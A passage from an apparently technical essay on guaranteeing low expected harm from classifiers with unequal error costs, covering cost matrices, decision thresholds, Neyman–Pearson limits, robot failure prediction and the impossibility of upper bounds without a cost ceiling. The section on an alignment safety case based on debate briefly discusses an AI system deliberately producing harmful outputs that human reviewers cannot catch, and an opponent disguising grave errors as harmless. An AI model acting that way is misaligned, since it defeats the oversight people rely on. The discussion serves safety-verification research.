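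The injury rate also can't safely be used to infer the death rate, because the reduction has differed at each level of severity. Waymo also pools miles from many versions of its software to get enough data. By the time a fleet has driven far enough to measure its fatal crash rate, much of the data comes from software that is no longer in use.

### What pushes errors towards costly cases, or away from them

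Dangerous situations are rare, partly because people try to avoid them, and a classifier learns least about situations that are rare in its training data. The thirty or so pedestrians in 30,000 road encounters might include none pushing a bicycle across an unlit road. Training with the zero-one loss doesn't compensate for this, because it counts every error equally.

The same condition can also make a case both harder to classify and more dangerous. Darkness makes a pedestrian harder for both the camera and the driver to see, so the detector errs more often when the driver is less able to make up for it. Similarly, drunk or speeding drivers are more likely to crash, and their crashes are more likely to be severe. A driverless car that keeps to the speed limit avoids many of the crashes caused by drinking and speeding, which may partly explain why its worst crashes fell the most.

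An adversary deliberately makes the correlation between errors and harm positive. Someone trying to get past a fraud detector has more reason to work on a large payment than on a small one, and will keep trying until something gets through. An opponent who can probe a classifier and choose which cases to send it comes close to the imaginary saboteur in the worst-case calculation.

But people take more care where they know the stakes are high. Designers can collect extra examples of pedestrians and test those cases harder. Driving more also helps them collect examples. Waymo says its cars drive so much that they now regularly encounter pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles. The cases where an error would do the most harm are also sometimes the easiest to classify. Missing a pedestrian ten metres ahead is more dangerous than missing one a hundred metres away, but the closer pedestrian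 is easier to detect because they fill much more of the image.

A classifier has to be much more accurate on the most harmful cases to offset the greater harm each error does. If the braking detector erred equally often on encounters with and without pedestrians, missed pedestrians, at 10,000 units of harm each, would still account for about ten-elevenths of the total. To bring their share down to half, the detector would have to err only a tenth as often on encounters with pedestrians as on those without.

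### The anticorrelation conjecture

Some researchers hope that human judgement makes errors less likely where they would do the most harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research assistant is safe when its training, which relies on human judgements, guarantees only a low error rate. The paper's main argument does not depend on that hope. It treats every remaining error as if it had the worst possible outcome, so it applies only where it would take many bad actions to do unacceptable damage.

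Buhl and colleagues suggest it is plausible that "human error is anticorrelated with the severity of error" in settings where a few errors could be disastrous. The people judging the AI's work would then tend to catch serious faults and miss trivial ones, so the errors that survived training would be inconsequential. This is one of several hopes they offer, and they say they are far from confident in them.

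The idea works only if the judge can tell which cases are serious, as most people can when they check a bank transfer more carefully than a shopping list. Buhl and colleagues themselves worry about claims that play on human biases, and about a system that deliberately produces harmful outputs where human judgement cannot catch them. The colonoscopy filter is a small piece of evidence against the idea, although its reviewer was a model. The filter caught about half of the harmless errors made by the two better models and about a tenth of the harmful ones.

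A proper test would need tasks with known answers and a set of errors ranging from trivial to grave. Someone other than the reviewers would grade each error's severity in advance, so that the grades could not depend on which errors the reviewers noticed. The experimenters would then compare the miss rates at each grade. Finding that reviewers miss grave errors less often would not be enough, because an error's expected harm is its miss rate multiplied by the harm it does when missed. If a grave error does a hundred times as much harm as a trivial one and reviewers miss it a tenth as often, its expected harm is still ten times as great.

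The sample would have to include many grave errors. Under the no-errors bound, reviewers would have to catch about 3,000 of them without a miss to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1 in 1,000. Grave errors are rare in ordinary work, so the experimenters would have to plant most of them, and planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. A further difficulty, which Buhl and colleagues point out, is that results from fields where answers can be checked, such as mathematics, may not carry over to fields where they cannot.

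The test would also need a round in which an opponent, human or AI, chooses the errors and tries to make the serious ones look harmless. Reviewers who do well on randomly planted errors might do much worse in this round, which more closely resembles reviewing a system that is trying to deceive them.

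## How are unequal costs written into a loss function?

A developer who knows that some errors do more harm than others can account for this when training the classifier or when setting the rule that turns its output into a decision. Researchers call this cost-sensitive learning. It takes the costs as given, and choosing them is a separate problem.

### The cost matrix

The usual starting point is a table, called a cost matrix, with a row for each decision and a column for each true state of affairs. For the braking detector it looks like this:

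| | Pedestrian | No pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | 1 |
| Drive on | 10,000 | 0 |

Elkan (2001) states in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that such a table makes sense only if the wrong decision in each column costs more than the right one. If braking on an empty road cost no more than driving on, the car should brake at every encounter and would not need a detector.

Multiplying every entry by the same positive number changes only the unit, and adding the same number to every entry changes only the baseline, so neither affects which decision is best. But all the entries must share one baseline, and Elkan shows that the cost matrix for a widely used dataset of German loan applicants breaks this rule. The matrix assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two outcomes. The two entries for refusal should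 be equal, because a refused applicant leaves the bank with the same cash either way, but the matrix counts the forgone profit as a loss of 1.

Elkan checks this with a bank that has one applicant of each of the four kinds. The bank loses 5 on the defaulter and gains 1 on the good customer it accepted, for a net loss of 4. A bank that lends to four good customers gains 4. The two results differ by 8, but the matrix gives a difference of 6.

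The faulty matrix still leads to the right decisions, because its mistake adds the same amount to both entries for applicants who would repay. It gets only the total wrong, but a harm bound limits that total. Similarly, the braking matrix has a 0 for braking when there is a pedestrian, even though braking jolts the passengers, because its entries measure extra harm compared with the right decision. A harm bound based on them therefore leaves out the jolts from justified braking.

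A matrix can also have more decisions than true states. Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, give the German bank a third option, deferring the decision, which costs ½ whether or not the applicant would default. If p is the probability of default, lending costs 5p on average and refusing costs 1 − p, so deferring has the lowest average cost when p is between 10% and 50%.

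### Where the threshold belongs

Suppose the detector outputs p, the probability that there is a pedestrian given what the camera sees. Write c_FP for the cost of a false positive (needless braking) and c_FN for the cost of a false negative (a missed pedestrian). Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and driving on has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Braking is at least as good when

(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

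which rearranges to

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

With equal costs, the threshold is one half, so the car brakes when a pedestrian is more likely than not. If needless braking costs 1 and failing to brake for a pedestrian costs 10,000, the threshold is 1 in 10,001, so the car should brake even when a pedestrian is very unlikely to be there. One encounter in 1,000 involves a pedestrian, so without a camera image the car would have to brake every time. The car should drive on only if the camera image is at least ten times as likely on an empty road as with a pedestrian present.

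The rule depends only on the ratio of the two costs, but it needs accurate probabilities near the threshold. A result in Kamalaruban and Williamson (2018), *Minimax Lower Bounds for Cost Sensitive Classification*, gives the penalty for ending up on the wrong side. In the units used here, a wrong decision adds

|p − threshold| × (c_FP + c_FN)

to the expected harm. If the detector puts the chance of a pedestrian at 1 in 20,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000, the car drives on and the expected harm is 10 units instead of about 1. The estimate was off by less than a thousandth. Such mistakes are also hard to find in testing. Among 30,000 encounters that truly have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pedestrian, there would be only three pedestrians on average.

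Some learning methods estimate probabilities poorly. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, which treats the features of a case as independent, tends to give values too close to 0 or 1, although it usually ranks cases correctly. For such methods, Elkan suggests finding the threshold by experiment. Sheng and Ling (2006), in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, tried this with decision trees on twelve datasets. They picked the threshold that gave the lowest total cost on held-back parts of the training data, and it beat the theoretical threshold on nine of the twelve datasets.

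Their cost ratios went no higher than 20 to 1. At 10,000 to 1, missing one pedestrian in the held-out data would count as much as 10,000 needless stops, so the search would mostly fit the threshold to the one or two pedestrians who were hardest to see.

### Costs that differ from case to case

The cost of an error often depends on the individual case as well as its class. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment of x dollars. Approving a fraudulent payment loses x, and approving a legitimate one earns 0.02x. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud.

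The same comparison of expected costs now gives a threshold for each payment. The bank should refuse when the probability of fraud is at least

(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

The threshold is about 40% for a $10 payment, 15% for $100 and 2% for $10,000. A braking detector could likewise use a lower threshold at higher speeds, where a collision would do more harm. The car would then have to estimate that harm, as well as the probability, when deciding whether to brake.

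### Weighting cases by their cost

In 2003 Zadrozny, Langford and Abe published a general method for costs of this kind, *Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting*. It rests on a short identity. If P(z) is the probability of case z, the expected harm E[WC] is the sum of P(z) × C(z) × W(z) over all cases. Now define a second distribution in which costly cases are more common:

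Q(z) = P(z) × C(z) / E[C]

Dividing by the mean cost E[C] makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Replacing P(z) × C(z) by E[C] × Q(z) in the sum gives

expected harm = E[C] × (error rate under Q)

For the road encounters, E[C] is about 11. Pedestrians appear in one encounter in 1,000 under P but in ten out of eleven under Q. Detector B, which misses one pedestrian in ten, has an error rate of 1 in 11 under Q, and multiplying that rate by 11 gives its harm of 1 unit per encounter. Detector A's error rate under Q is about 1 in 110,000, so the two error rates differ by a factor of 10,000, as the harms do.

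Multiplying any error-rate bound for data drawn from Q by E[C] therefore gives a harm bound. If costs have a ceiling B, one way to get such data is rejection sampling, which draws cases from the original distribution and keeps each with probability C/B. Here it keeps every pedestrian and one in 10,000 of the other encounters. From 30,000 encounters, it keeps about thirty pedestrians and three others.

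If the detector gets all 33 right, the no-errors bound limits its error rate under Q to about 1 in 11, and its expected harm to about 1 unit per encounter. That is no better than multiplying the original bound of 1 in 10,000 by the ceiling of 10,000. The two always agree for a clean test, because rejection sampling keeps about n × E[C]/B of the n cases, and so the harm bound comes to

E[C] × ln(1/δ) / (n × E[C]/B) = B × ln(1/δ) / n

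The mean cost cancels out, leaving the ceiling. Weighting the cases instead of discarding them would not help much, because the same thirty pedestrians would still have nearly all of the weight.

The method gives a tighter bound than multiplying the error rate by the ceiling when the classifier's errors do little harm. Suppose a detector brakes needlessly 300 times in the 30,000 encounters and misses nobody. Its error rate is about 1%, and multiplying that by the ceiling gives a bound of 100 units, which is more than the 11 units of harm a detector would do if it were always wrong. But the 33 cases kept by rejection sampling have only about a 3% chance of including any of the 300 errors, so the method's harm bound will usually still be 1 unit.

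Testers can get a much lower harm bound if they collect data in the proportions of Q. With 30,000 clean tests drawn from Q, the bound falls to 0.0011 units. About 27,000 of those tests would have to involve pedestrians, and the pedestrians would have to resemble those on real roads. The testers would also need to know how common pedestrians are on those roads, because E[C] depends on that frequency.

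Zadrozny, Langford and Abe repeat the rejection sampling several times and combine the resulting classifiers, so that training uses more of the common cases. Elkan had earlier derived the right proportions for two fixed costs. If a learning method uses a threshold of one half, developers should multiply the number of negative examples by c_FP/c_FN, which here means keeping one pedestrian-free encounter in 10,000.

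Elkan nevertheless doubted that rebalancing helps much. It has little effect on the models that standard Bayesian methods learn or on how decision trees grow, although it strongly affects how the trees are pruned. When all classes but one are rare, the tree-learning program C4.5 often prunes a tree to a single node that always predicts the common class. Elkan advised training on the original data, without rebalancing, and applying the cost threshold to the resulting probabilities.

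### When moving the threshold is not enough

Elkan's recipe gives the same decisions as building the costs into training when data is unlimited and the model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that the recipe can fail for simpler models, even when a model of the same kind could make the best decisions.

In their example each case has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The second measurement is uniform between 0 and 1. The first follows a bell curve with standard deviation x₂, centred on x₂ for positive cases and on −x₂ for negative ones. The logarithm of the odds that a case is positive then works out as 2x₁/x₂, so for a probability threshold t the best rule is to predict positive when

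x₁ ≥ ½ × ln(t/(1 − t)) × x₂

With x₁ on the horizontal axis, the boundary is a straight line through the origin whose slope depends on the costs. If the costs are equal, it is the vertical line x₁ = 0. If missing a positive case costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm, it is the line x₁ = −4.6x₂.

A linear model trained without costs uses only x₁, because the problem is symmetrical, so its boundary is a vertical line. Changing the threshold after training moves the line left or right but cannot tilt it, so no threshold gives the correct boundary. Training with the costs can give the line the correct slope.

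How the costs enter the training loss also matters. Training programs rarely minimise the number of errors directly, because small changes to a model usually leave that number unchanged. They minimise a smoother substitute, most often cross entropy, which penalises the model more the less probability it gave to the true answer. Weighted cross entropy multiplies that penalty by the cost of the error. Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that it can still lead a linear model to the wrong boundary. The weighted hinge loss, which depends on which side of the boundary a case falls on and by what margin, leads to the right one under fairly mild conditions.

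They also trained linear models on 500 of the German loan applicants. The average cost per applicant was 0.80 with ordinary training, 0.69 after a search for the best threshold, and 0.63 with a loss built from the cost matrix. Moving the threshold achieved about two-thirds of the reduction that the cost-based loss did. Accuracy fell from 69% to 58% with the cost-based loss, as expected when a model makes more low-cost errors to avoid high-cost ones. They used the matrix that Elkan criticised, but its flaw adds the same amount to every method's total. On two problems with three classes, the threshold search slightly increased the cost.

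The gap narrowed with a four-layer neural network. A large modern network may lose little by using Elkan's recipe, although these experiments tested cost ratios only up to 5 to 1. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, make the same criticism of threshold methods for a wider family of performance measures. They offer training losses with guarantees that apply when the family of models is limited and the amount of data is finite.

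### How much data any method needs

Kamalaruban and Williamson ask how well the best possible learning method could do on the least favourable problem. They scale the two costs so that they add up to 1 and call the smaller one m. They then prove that the learner's expected harm must exceed that of the best classifier by at least a constant times

m^(3/2) × √(V/n)

where n is the number of training cases and V is the VC dimension, which measures how rich the family of classifiers is. (It is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.) Halving this minimum therefore takes four times as much data. If no case has a probability close to the threshold, the minimum can fall faster, in proportion to 1/n.

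The minimum is lower when the costs are more unequal. Converted back to units of harm, it is about seventy times lower for costs of 1 and 10,000 than for costs of 1 and 1. This is probably because a learner can always choose the less harmful error. A car that brakes at every encounter never does more than 1 unit of harm per encounter, however much harm missing a pedestrian would do. The result is only a lower limit and does not show that any practical method comes near it.

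### A separate limit for each kind of error

A cost matrix requires someone to put a needless stop and a pedestrian's death on the same scale. Developers can avoid this by limiting the share of pedestrians the detector may miss, then making needless braking as rare as they can within that limit. This approach, called Neyman–Pearson classification, comes from the statistical theory of hypothesis tests. According to the review *Imbalanced classification* (2020), cost-sensitive learning does not offer explicit control over one kind of error.

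A threshold that just meets the limit on the available data will often exceed it on new data. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each and set the threshold so that the more serious error occurred in no more than 5% of the relevant cases in each dataset. The true rate was above 5% for about half of the resulting classifiers, and cross-validation did no better.

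Their remedy, called an umbrella algorithm because it covers many learning methods, leaves a safety margin of the right size. In the braking example, a developer first trains the detector to score how clear the road looks in each encounter. The car drives on if the score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer scores n pedestrian encounters that were not used in training, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the k-th.

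To choose k, imagine the score that exactly a fraction α of all pedestrians would exceed. The miss rate is above α only if the threshold is below this score, which means that at least k of the n held-out pedestrians scored below it. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so the binomial distribution gives the probability of that happening:

v(k) = Σ (n choose j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j), summed from j = k to n

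The developer takes the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ. The most cautious choice is k = n, which puts the threshold at the highest score of any held-out pedestrian. In that case v(n) is (1 − α)ⁿ, the same expression as in the no-errors bound. If (1 − α)ⁿ is larger than δ, the method cannot guarantee the limit.

When α and δ are both 5%, the minimum is 59 held-out cases. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, it is again about 30,000 pedestrians. A developer who had only thirty pedestrians and used half for training, as Tong and colleagues do, could not guarantee a miss rate below 18%. The default limit in their algorithm is 5%. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same procedure for data in multi-dimensional arrays and sets the limit at 10%. Both limits are far looser than a braking detector would need.

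Tong and colleagues also tried the method on forecasts of state-led mass killings. Only 60 of their 6,365 observations came before the start of one, so a classifier that minimised the error rate might miss most of them. They suggest using their best model with a 20% limit on missed killings, at 90% confidence, for political scientists who would accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases (about 2,500 in this dataset).

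A limit on the miss rate does not depend on how common the serious cases are. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) illustrates this with two overlapping bell curves. When the less serious class becomes twice as common as the other, the rule that minimises the overall error rate misses 25.7% of the serious cases, while the Neyman–Pearson rule still misses 5%. A limit on the share of pedestrians missed in a quiet suburb would also hold in a city centre, if the pedestrians in both places were equally easy to see. But the expected harm per encounter would rise, because there would be more pedestrians to miss.

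Later work relaxes some of the method's assumptions. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for mislabeled data. If some held-out "pedestrians" are really lamp posts, for example, the uncorrected threshold is needlessly cautious. The software package *HNPclassifier* (2026) handles several classes ranked by severity. For each class, the user sets a limit on how often the classifier puts its members into a less severe class, and a confidence level for that limit. *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2024) finds that for some families of classifiers the excess error falls only as the inverse square root of the amount of data, while others allow a faster rate.

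### Predicting robot failures

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) applies separate limits to a system that uses a robot's camera images to predict whether the robot is about to fail, so that a backup can take over. The paper begins with a small example of why the overall error rate is a poor target. An observation and an unseen disturbance are each uniform between −1 and 1, and the robot fails if they add up to 1 or more, which happens 12.5% of the time. No observation makes failure more likely than success, so the predictor with the lowest error rate always predicts success. It is right 87.5% of the time but misses every failure, and more data would not change that.

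Their guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a classifier picked at random from a distribution over many classifiers. The developer fixes one such distribution, the prior, before seeing the training data, and then trains a second one, the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

where N is the number of training cases and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. Farid and colleagues replace the overall error with a weighted average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Putting all the weight on the miss rate gives a bound on that rate alone.

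This makes the bound looser when failures are rare, because it divides the square-root term by a cautious estimate of their share of the data. In the drone experiments below, at least a quarter of the cases were failures. For 30,000 road encounters that included thirty pedestrians, the term would be at least 12, and the bound would be useless because a miss rate cannot exceed 1.

In the main experiment, a drone flew among obstacles using depth images. It needed about half a second to stop, so the predictor had to predict a crash at least that far ahead. The researchers trained the prior on 10,000 simulated environments and the posterior on another 10,000.

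| | Random obstacles | Hidden obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Flights that would crash, in simulation | 25.3% | 51.4% |
| Bound on the predictor's error rate | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Measured error rate, in simulation | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| Errors in 15 real flights | 1 | 2 |

The separate bounds on misses and false alarms also stayed close to the measured rates in simulation as the researchers varied the weight on misses. But for the real flights, they chose the predictors with the tightest bound on the overall error rate. These predictors caught all 11 crashes, and their three errors were all false alarms. By the no-errors formula, catching 11 out of 11 is still compatible with a true miss rate of about a quarter.

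The team also tested a robot arm that picked up mugs. In one of three settings, the predictor was wrong in 4 of 30 real trials, or 13.3%, slightly above the bound of 13.0%. The small number of trials could explain this, or differences between the simulator and the real arm, which the bound does not cover.

Much of the later work on robot failures guarantees a limit on false alarms but not on missed failures. It uses conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from the scores of past cases so that a new case of the same kind will exceed it with at most a chosen probability. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) both calibrate their detectors on successful runs, so the guarantee covers only how often the detector raises an alarm during a run that would have succeeded. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) also calibrates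 on normal runs, but treats even the false-alarm limit as approximate because it omits the usual correction for small samples.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains the choice by noting that a system that keeps raising false alarms is impractical, and that nobody can guarantee a detector will catch failures in unfamiliar situations without data on failures or assumptions about those situations. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) is an exception. It calibrates separately on failures, and so guarantees that the detector will catch at least a certain share of them.

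Conformal guarantees also hold only on average over possible calibration sets. In a small example, Farid and colleagues found that many individual predictors calibrated this way exceeded the promised error rate, although their average error rate was well below it.

For the braking detector, a guarantee calibrated on pedestrian-free encounters would limit needless stops, which each add 1 unit of loss, but not missed pedestrians. Detector B would satisfy this guarantee perfectly because it never brakes needlessly.

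## What can be guaranteed when one error has no known maximum cost?

In the braking example so far, no error does more than 10,000 units of harm, and most of the harm bounds for the detector depend on that number. For many systems, nobody can name such a maximum, or the only defensible one is enormous.

### Testing with a known ceiling

Let L be the harm that actually occurs on a case, which is the cost of the error if the classifier makes one and zero otherwise. Testers want an upper limit on the mean of L, the expected harm. The standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality. If L always lies between 0 and a ceiling B, and the n test cases are independent, then with confidence 1 − δ

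expected harm ≤ observed average harm + B × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

If one encounter can do at most 10,000 units of harm, and 30 million encounters pass without any, the upper limit on average harm at 95% confidence is 2.2 units per encounter. That is more than the 1 unit per encounter that Detector B does, though it misses one pedestrian in ten. Lowering the limit to 0.001 units would take 150 trillion encounters without harm.

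Hoeffding's margin is this wide because it allows for the most variable harm that the ceiling permits, with half of the cases costing nothing and half costing B. A test without any harm is strong evidence against that, and the reasoning behind the no-errors bound makes use of it. If the expected harm is h and no case can do more than B, then harm must occur on at least a fraction h/B of cases. The chance of n harm-free cases in a row is therefore at most (1 − h/B)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives

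expected harm ≤ B × (1 − δ^(1/n)) ≤ B × ln(1/δ) / n

To certify an expected harm below h, testers need

n ≥ B × ln(1/δ) / h

harm-free cases. With B at 10,000 and h at 0.001, that is about 30 million. Showing that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians took the same number of ordinary encounters, because that miss rate does 0.001 units of harm per encounter.

A real detector will sometimes brake needlessly, so its test will not be harm-free. In 2005 the statistician Norbert Gaffke proposed a method that covers such tests. The tester adds one imaginary case with harm at the ceiling, gives all n + 1 cases random weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of their harms. The tester repeats this for many draws of the weights, and the upper limit is the value that 95% of the averages stay below. For a harm-free test, the limit equals B × (1 − δ^(1/n)). If the detector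 brakes needlessly 30,000 times in 30 million encounters and does no other harm, the observed average is 0.001 and the limit is about 0.002.

Gaffke conjectured that the method was valid but did not prove it. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*, report that Vlassis and Thomas have now proved it, and find in simulations that its intervals are the shortest of those they compared. Another method, the empirical Bernstein interval, uses the sample variance. The formula in Jain, Hickernell and colleagues (2026), *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*, gives a limit of 0.0034 for the 30 million harm-free encounters, about three times as high as the limit from Gaffke's method.

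With any of these methods, the limit for a harm-free test is proportional to B. The 10,000 units for a missed pedestrian are an average that assumes one miss in twenty ends in a collision that does 200,000 units of harm. Testers who don't trust the one-in-twenty figure, and count only the harm that occurs, must set B at 200,000 and need 600 million harm-free encounters. If one missed obstacle could start a pile-up as bad as fifty such collisions, B is 10 million and they need 30 billion.

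### Removing the ceiling

Without a ceiling on the harm one error can do, no number of tests can guarantee a useful bound on the average harm. This follows from a theorem that Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage published in 1956. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) states it for outcomes that can be arbitrarily large in both directions. Suppose a rule turns any sample of n independent outcomes into a range of values, and the range contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − α for every distribution that has a finite mean. Then, for every such distribution, the range also contains any other fixed number with probability at least 1 − α. The range meets the guarantee only by ruling out almost nothing, and its expected width is infinite.

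Harm cannot fall below zero, so the theorem in this form does not quite apply. Zhu and Duchi (2026) explain in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* that a known minimum makes it possible to put a lower bound on the mean. It does not help with an upper bound, and the proof of this is short.

Let U be the upper limit that some rule calculates from the sample. Suppose that for every distribution of harm with a finite mean, U is at least as large as the expected harm with probability 1 − δ or more. Let P be the true distribution, with mean μ, and pick any larger number y. Now imagine a second world, P′, in which a case comes from P with probability 1 − η and is otherwise an accident that costs

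v = (y − (1 − η) × μ) / η

The expected harm in the second world is (1 − η) × μ + η × v, which equals y. A sample of n cases contains no accident with probability at least 1 − nη, and a sample without an accident looks like a sample from P. Because the rule is valid in the second world, U must be at least y there with probability 1 − δ. So on samples from P, U must be at least y with probability 1 − δ − nη.

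We can make the term nη negligible by making the accident rarer and increasing its harm to compensate. Since y can also be any number, the rule must return an infinite limit with probability at least 1 − δ, even for a system that never does any harm.

For example, suppose a detector has gone through 30 million test encounters without causing harm. It may be perfect, or one encounter in 3 billion may end in an accident that does 3 billion units of harm. In the second case, the expected harm is 1 unit per encounter, as bad as detector B, and the test had a 99% chance of missing the accident. If the accident did 3 trillion units of harm, the expected harm would be 1,000 units per encounter, and the chance of missing it would still be 99%.

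An accident of 3 billion units is as bad as 15,000 collisions with pedestrians, which no single braking error could plausibly cause. But testers know this from their understanding of cars and roads, not from the 30 million encounters.

Common methods give no warning of the problem. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, examine programs that estimate a system's average reward or cost by simulating it many times. In one of their examples, a large reward that occurs in about one run in 1,000 accounts for the whole average. They drew samples of 500 runs and calculated the textbook 95% confidence interval from each. Only about 39% of the intervals contained the true mean. The other samples included no large reward, so every run gave the same reward and the interval had zero width. PRISM and UPPAAL SMC, two established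 programs of this kind, used a close relative of the textbook interval by default.

### Why frequency is different

The hidden accident adds at most η, or one in 3 billion, to the error rate, because an error counts as 1 however much harm it does. The zero-one loss is at most 1 by definition, which is why the no-errors bound needed no assumption about the distribution of cases. The harm from an error has a maximum only if something in the world limits it.

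Testers can bound how often harm exceeds any chosen level, just as they can bound the error rate, because each encounter gives a yes-or-no answer. If none of 30 million encounters does more than a million units of harm, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10 million do. But they cannot say how much harm those encounters would do, and the mean harm per encounter depends on that amount.

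Lower limits on expected harm don't need a ceiling either. Suppose one of the 30 million encounters ends in a collision causing 200,000 units of harm and the rest are harmless. Gaffke's method, with the imaginary case set to zero, gives a 95% confidence lower limit of 0.00034 units on the expected harm. Budde and colleagues calculate a simpler lower limit by setting a small fraction of the largest observations to zero and averaging the rest. This limit approaches the true mean as the sample grows, but nobody can tell from the sample how close it is. Test data alone can therefore show that a system is too harmful, but never that its expected harm is acceptably low.

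### Assuming a limit on a moment

Jain and colleagues list three conditions for the impossibility. Every distribution under consideration must have a finite mean, every number must be the mean of one of them, and a mixture of any two must also be under consideration. A ceiling on cost breaks the second condition because no mean can exceed it.

The proof still holds if we assume that the variance is finite, because the accident in it has a finite cost and so the second world has a finite variance too. The assumption is useful only if it sets a numerical bound, such as E[L²] ≤ 100,000.

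Given such a number, testers can use the earlier bound from Hölder's inequality, with ln(1/δ)/n in place of the error rate. If the p-th moment E[L^p] is at most M, for some p above 1, a harm-free test gives

expected harm ≤ (ln(1/δ) / n)^(1 − 1/p) × M^(1/p)

The table applies this to the road encounters. Each row takes one fact about the costs as known and ignores the others.

| Known fact about the harm | Limit falls in proportion to | Harm-free encounters needed for a limit of 0.001 |
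|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 1/n | 30 million |
| Fourth moment | 1/n^(3/4) | 650 million |
| Second moment | 1/n^(1/2) | 300 billion |
| Moment of order 1.5 | 1/n^(1/3) | 3 quadrillion |
| Mean cost of an error | does not fall | no number is enough |

No method could improve on the second-moment limit without more information. After 30 million harm-free encounters, the limit is 0.1 units. Suppose the only harm comes from an accident that happens once in 10 million encounters and does a million units of harm. Its second moment is 100,000, the same as for the road encounters, and its expected harm is 0.1 units. The chance that it doesn't appear in 30 million encounters is 5%, which is the risk the tester agreed to accept.

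These calculations apply to a single classifier that was fixed before the test and did no harm during it. Learning theorists want limits that also hold when the observed loss is above zero and when the same data helped to choose the classifier. In *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013) prove such limits for all the classifiers in a family at once. They consider the proofs of Vapnik's one-sided versions, published in 1998, incorrect or incomplete.

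Their proof relies on frequencies being easy to certify. The expected loss equals the area under the curve that shows, for each threshold t, the probability of a loss above t. At moderate thresholds, the observed frequency of larger losses is close to the true one. At very high thresholds the data are uninformative, so the proof uses the moment assumption, under which a loss with p-th moment M exceeds t with probability at most M/t^p. Combining the two parts shows that the gap between true and observed loss shrinks roughly as 1/n^(1 − 1/p) when p is between 1 and 2, and roughly as 1/√n when p is 2 or more.

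The upper limit on the true loss depends on the true second moment, which the tester doesn't know, while the matching lower limit depends only on the second moment observed in the sample. So here too, the data alone can give a lower limit, but an upper limit needs a number from outside the data. A follow-up paper, *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (Cortes, Mohri and Suresh, 2020), gives generally tighter limits under the same assumption.

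### PAC-Bayes bounds for finite moments

PAC-Bayes bounds, which Farid and colleagues used to predict robot failures, usually require a bounded loss as well. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, say that most attempts to drop this requirement had serious drawbacks. Some of the resulting bounds grow in proportion to 1/δ instead of log(1/δ), which at a δ of one in a million is a factor of a million instead of about 14. Others contain terms that often stop the bound from shrinking as the amount of data grows.

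The method in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2024) comes from Pierre Alquier's doctoral thesis. It splits each loss at a threshold T. The part up to T is bounded, so an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound covers it. The moment assumption limits the average of the part above T. Raising T loosens the first limit and tightens the second, so the best threshold balances the two.

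A harm-free test of a single classifier shows the balance in its simplest form. If the second moment is at most M, the two parts add up to

expected harm ≤ T × ln(1/δ) / n + M / (4T)

For 30 million encounters and a second moment of 100,000, the best threshold is 500,000 units. The test and the assumption then each contribute 0.05 to the limit, and the total of 0.1 agrees with Hölder's inequality.

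Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues recommend a threshold that grows with the amount of data. With that threshold, the gap shrinks as 1/n^(1 − 1/p) when the loss has a bounded pth moment. This rate is 1/√n for the second moment and approaches 1/n as p increases. At the faster rates, the bound also multiplies the observed loss by a factor somewhat above 1, which loosens the bound unless that loss is zero.

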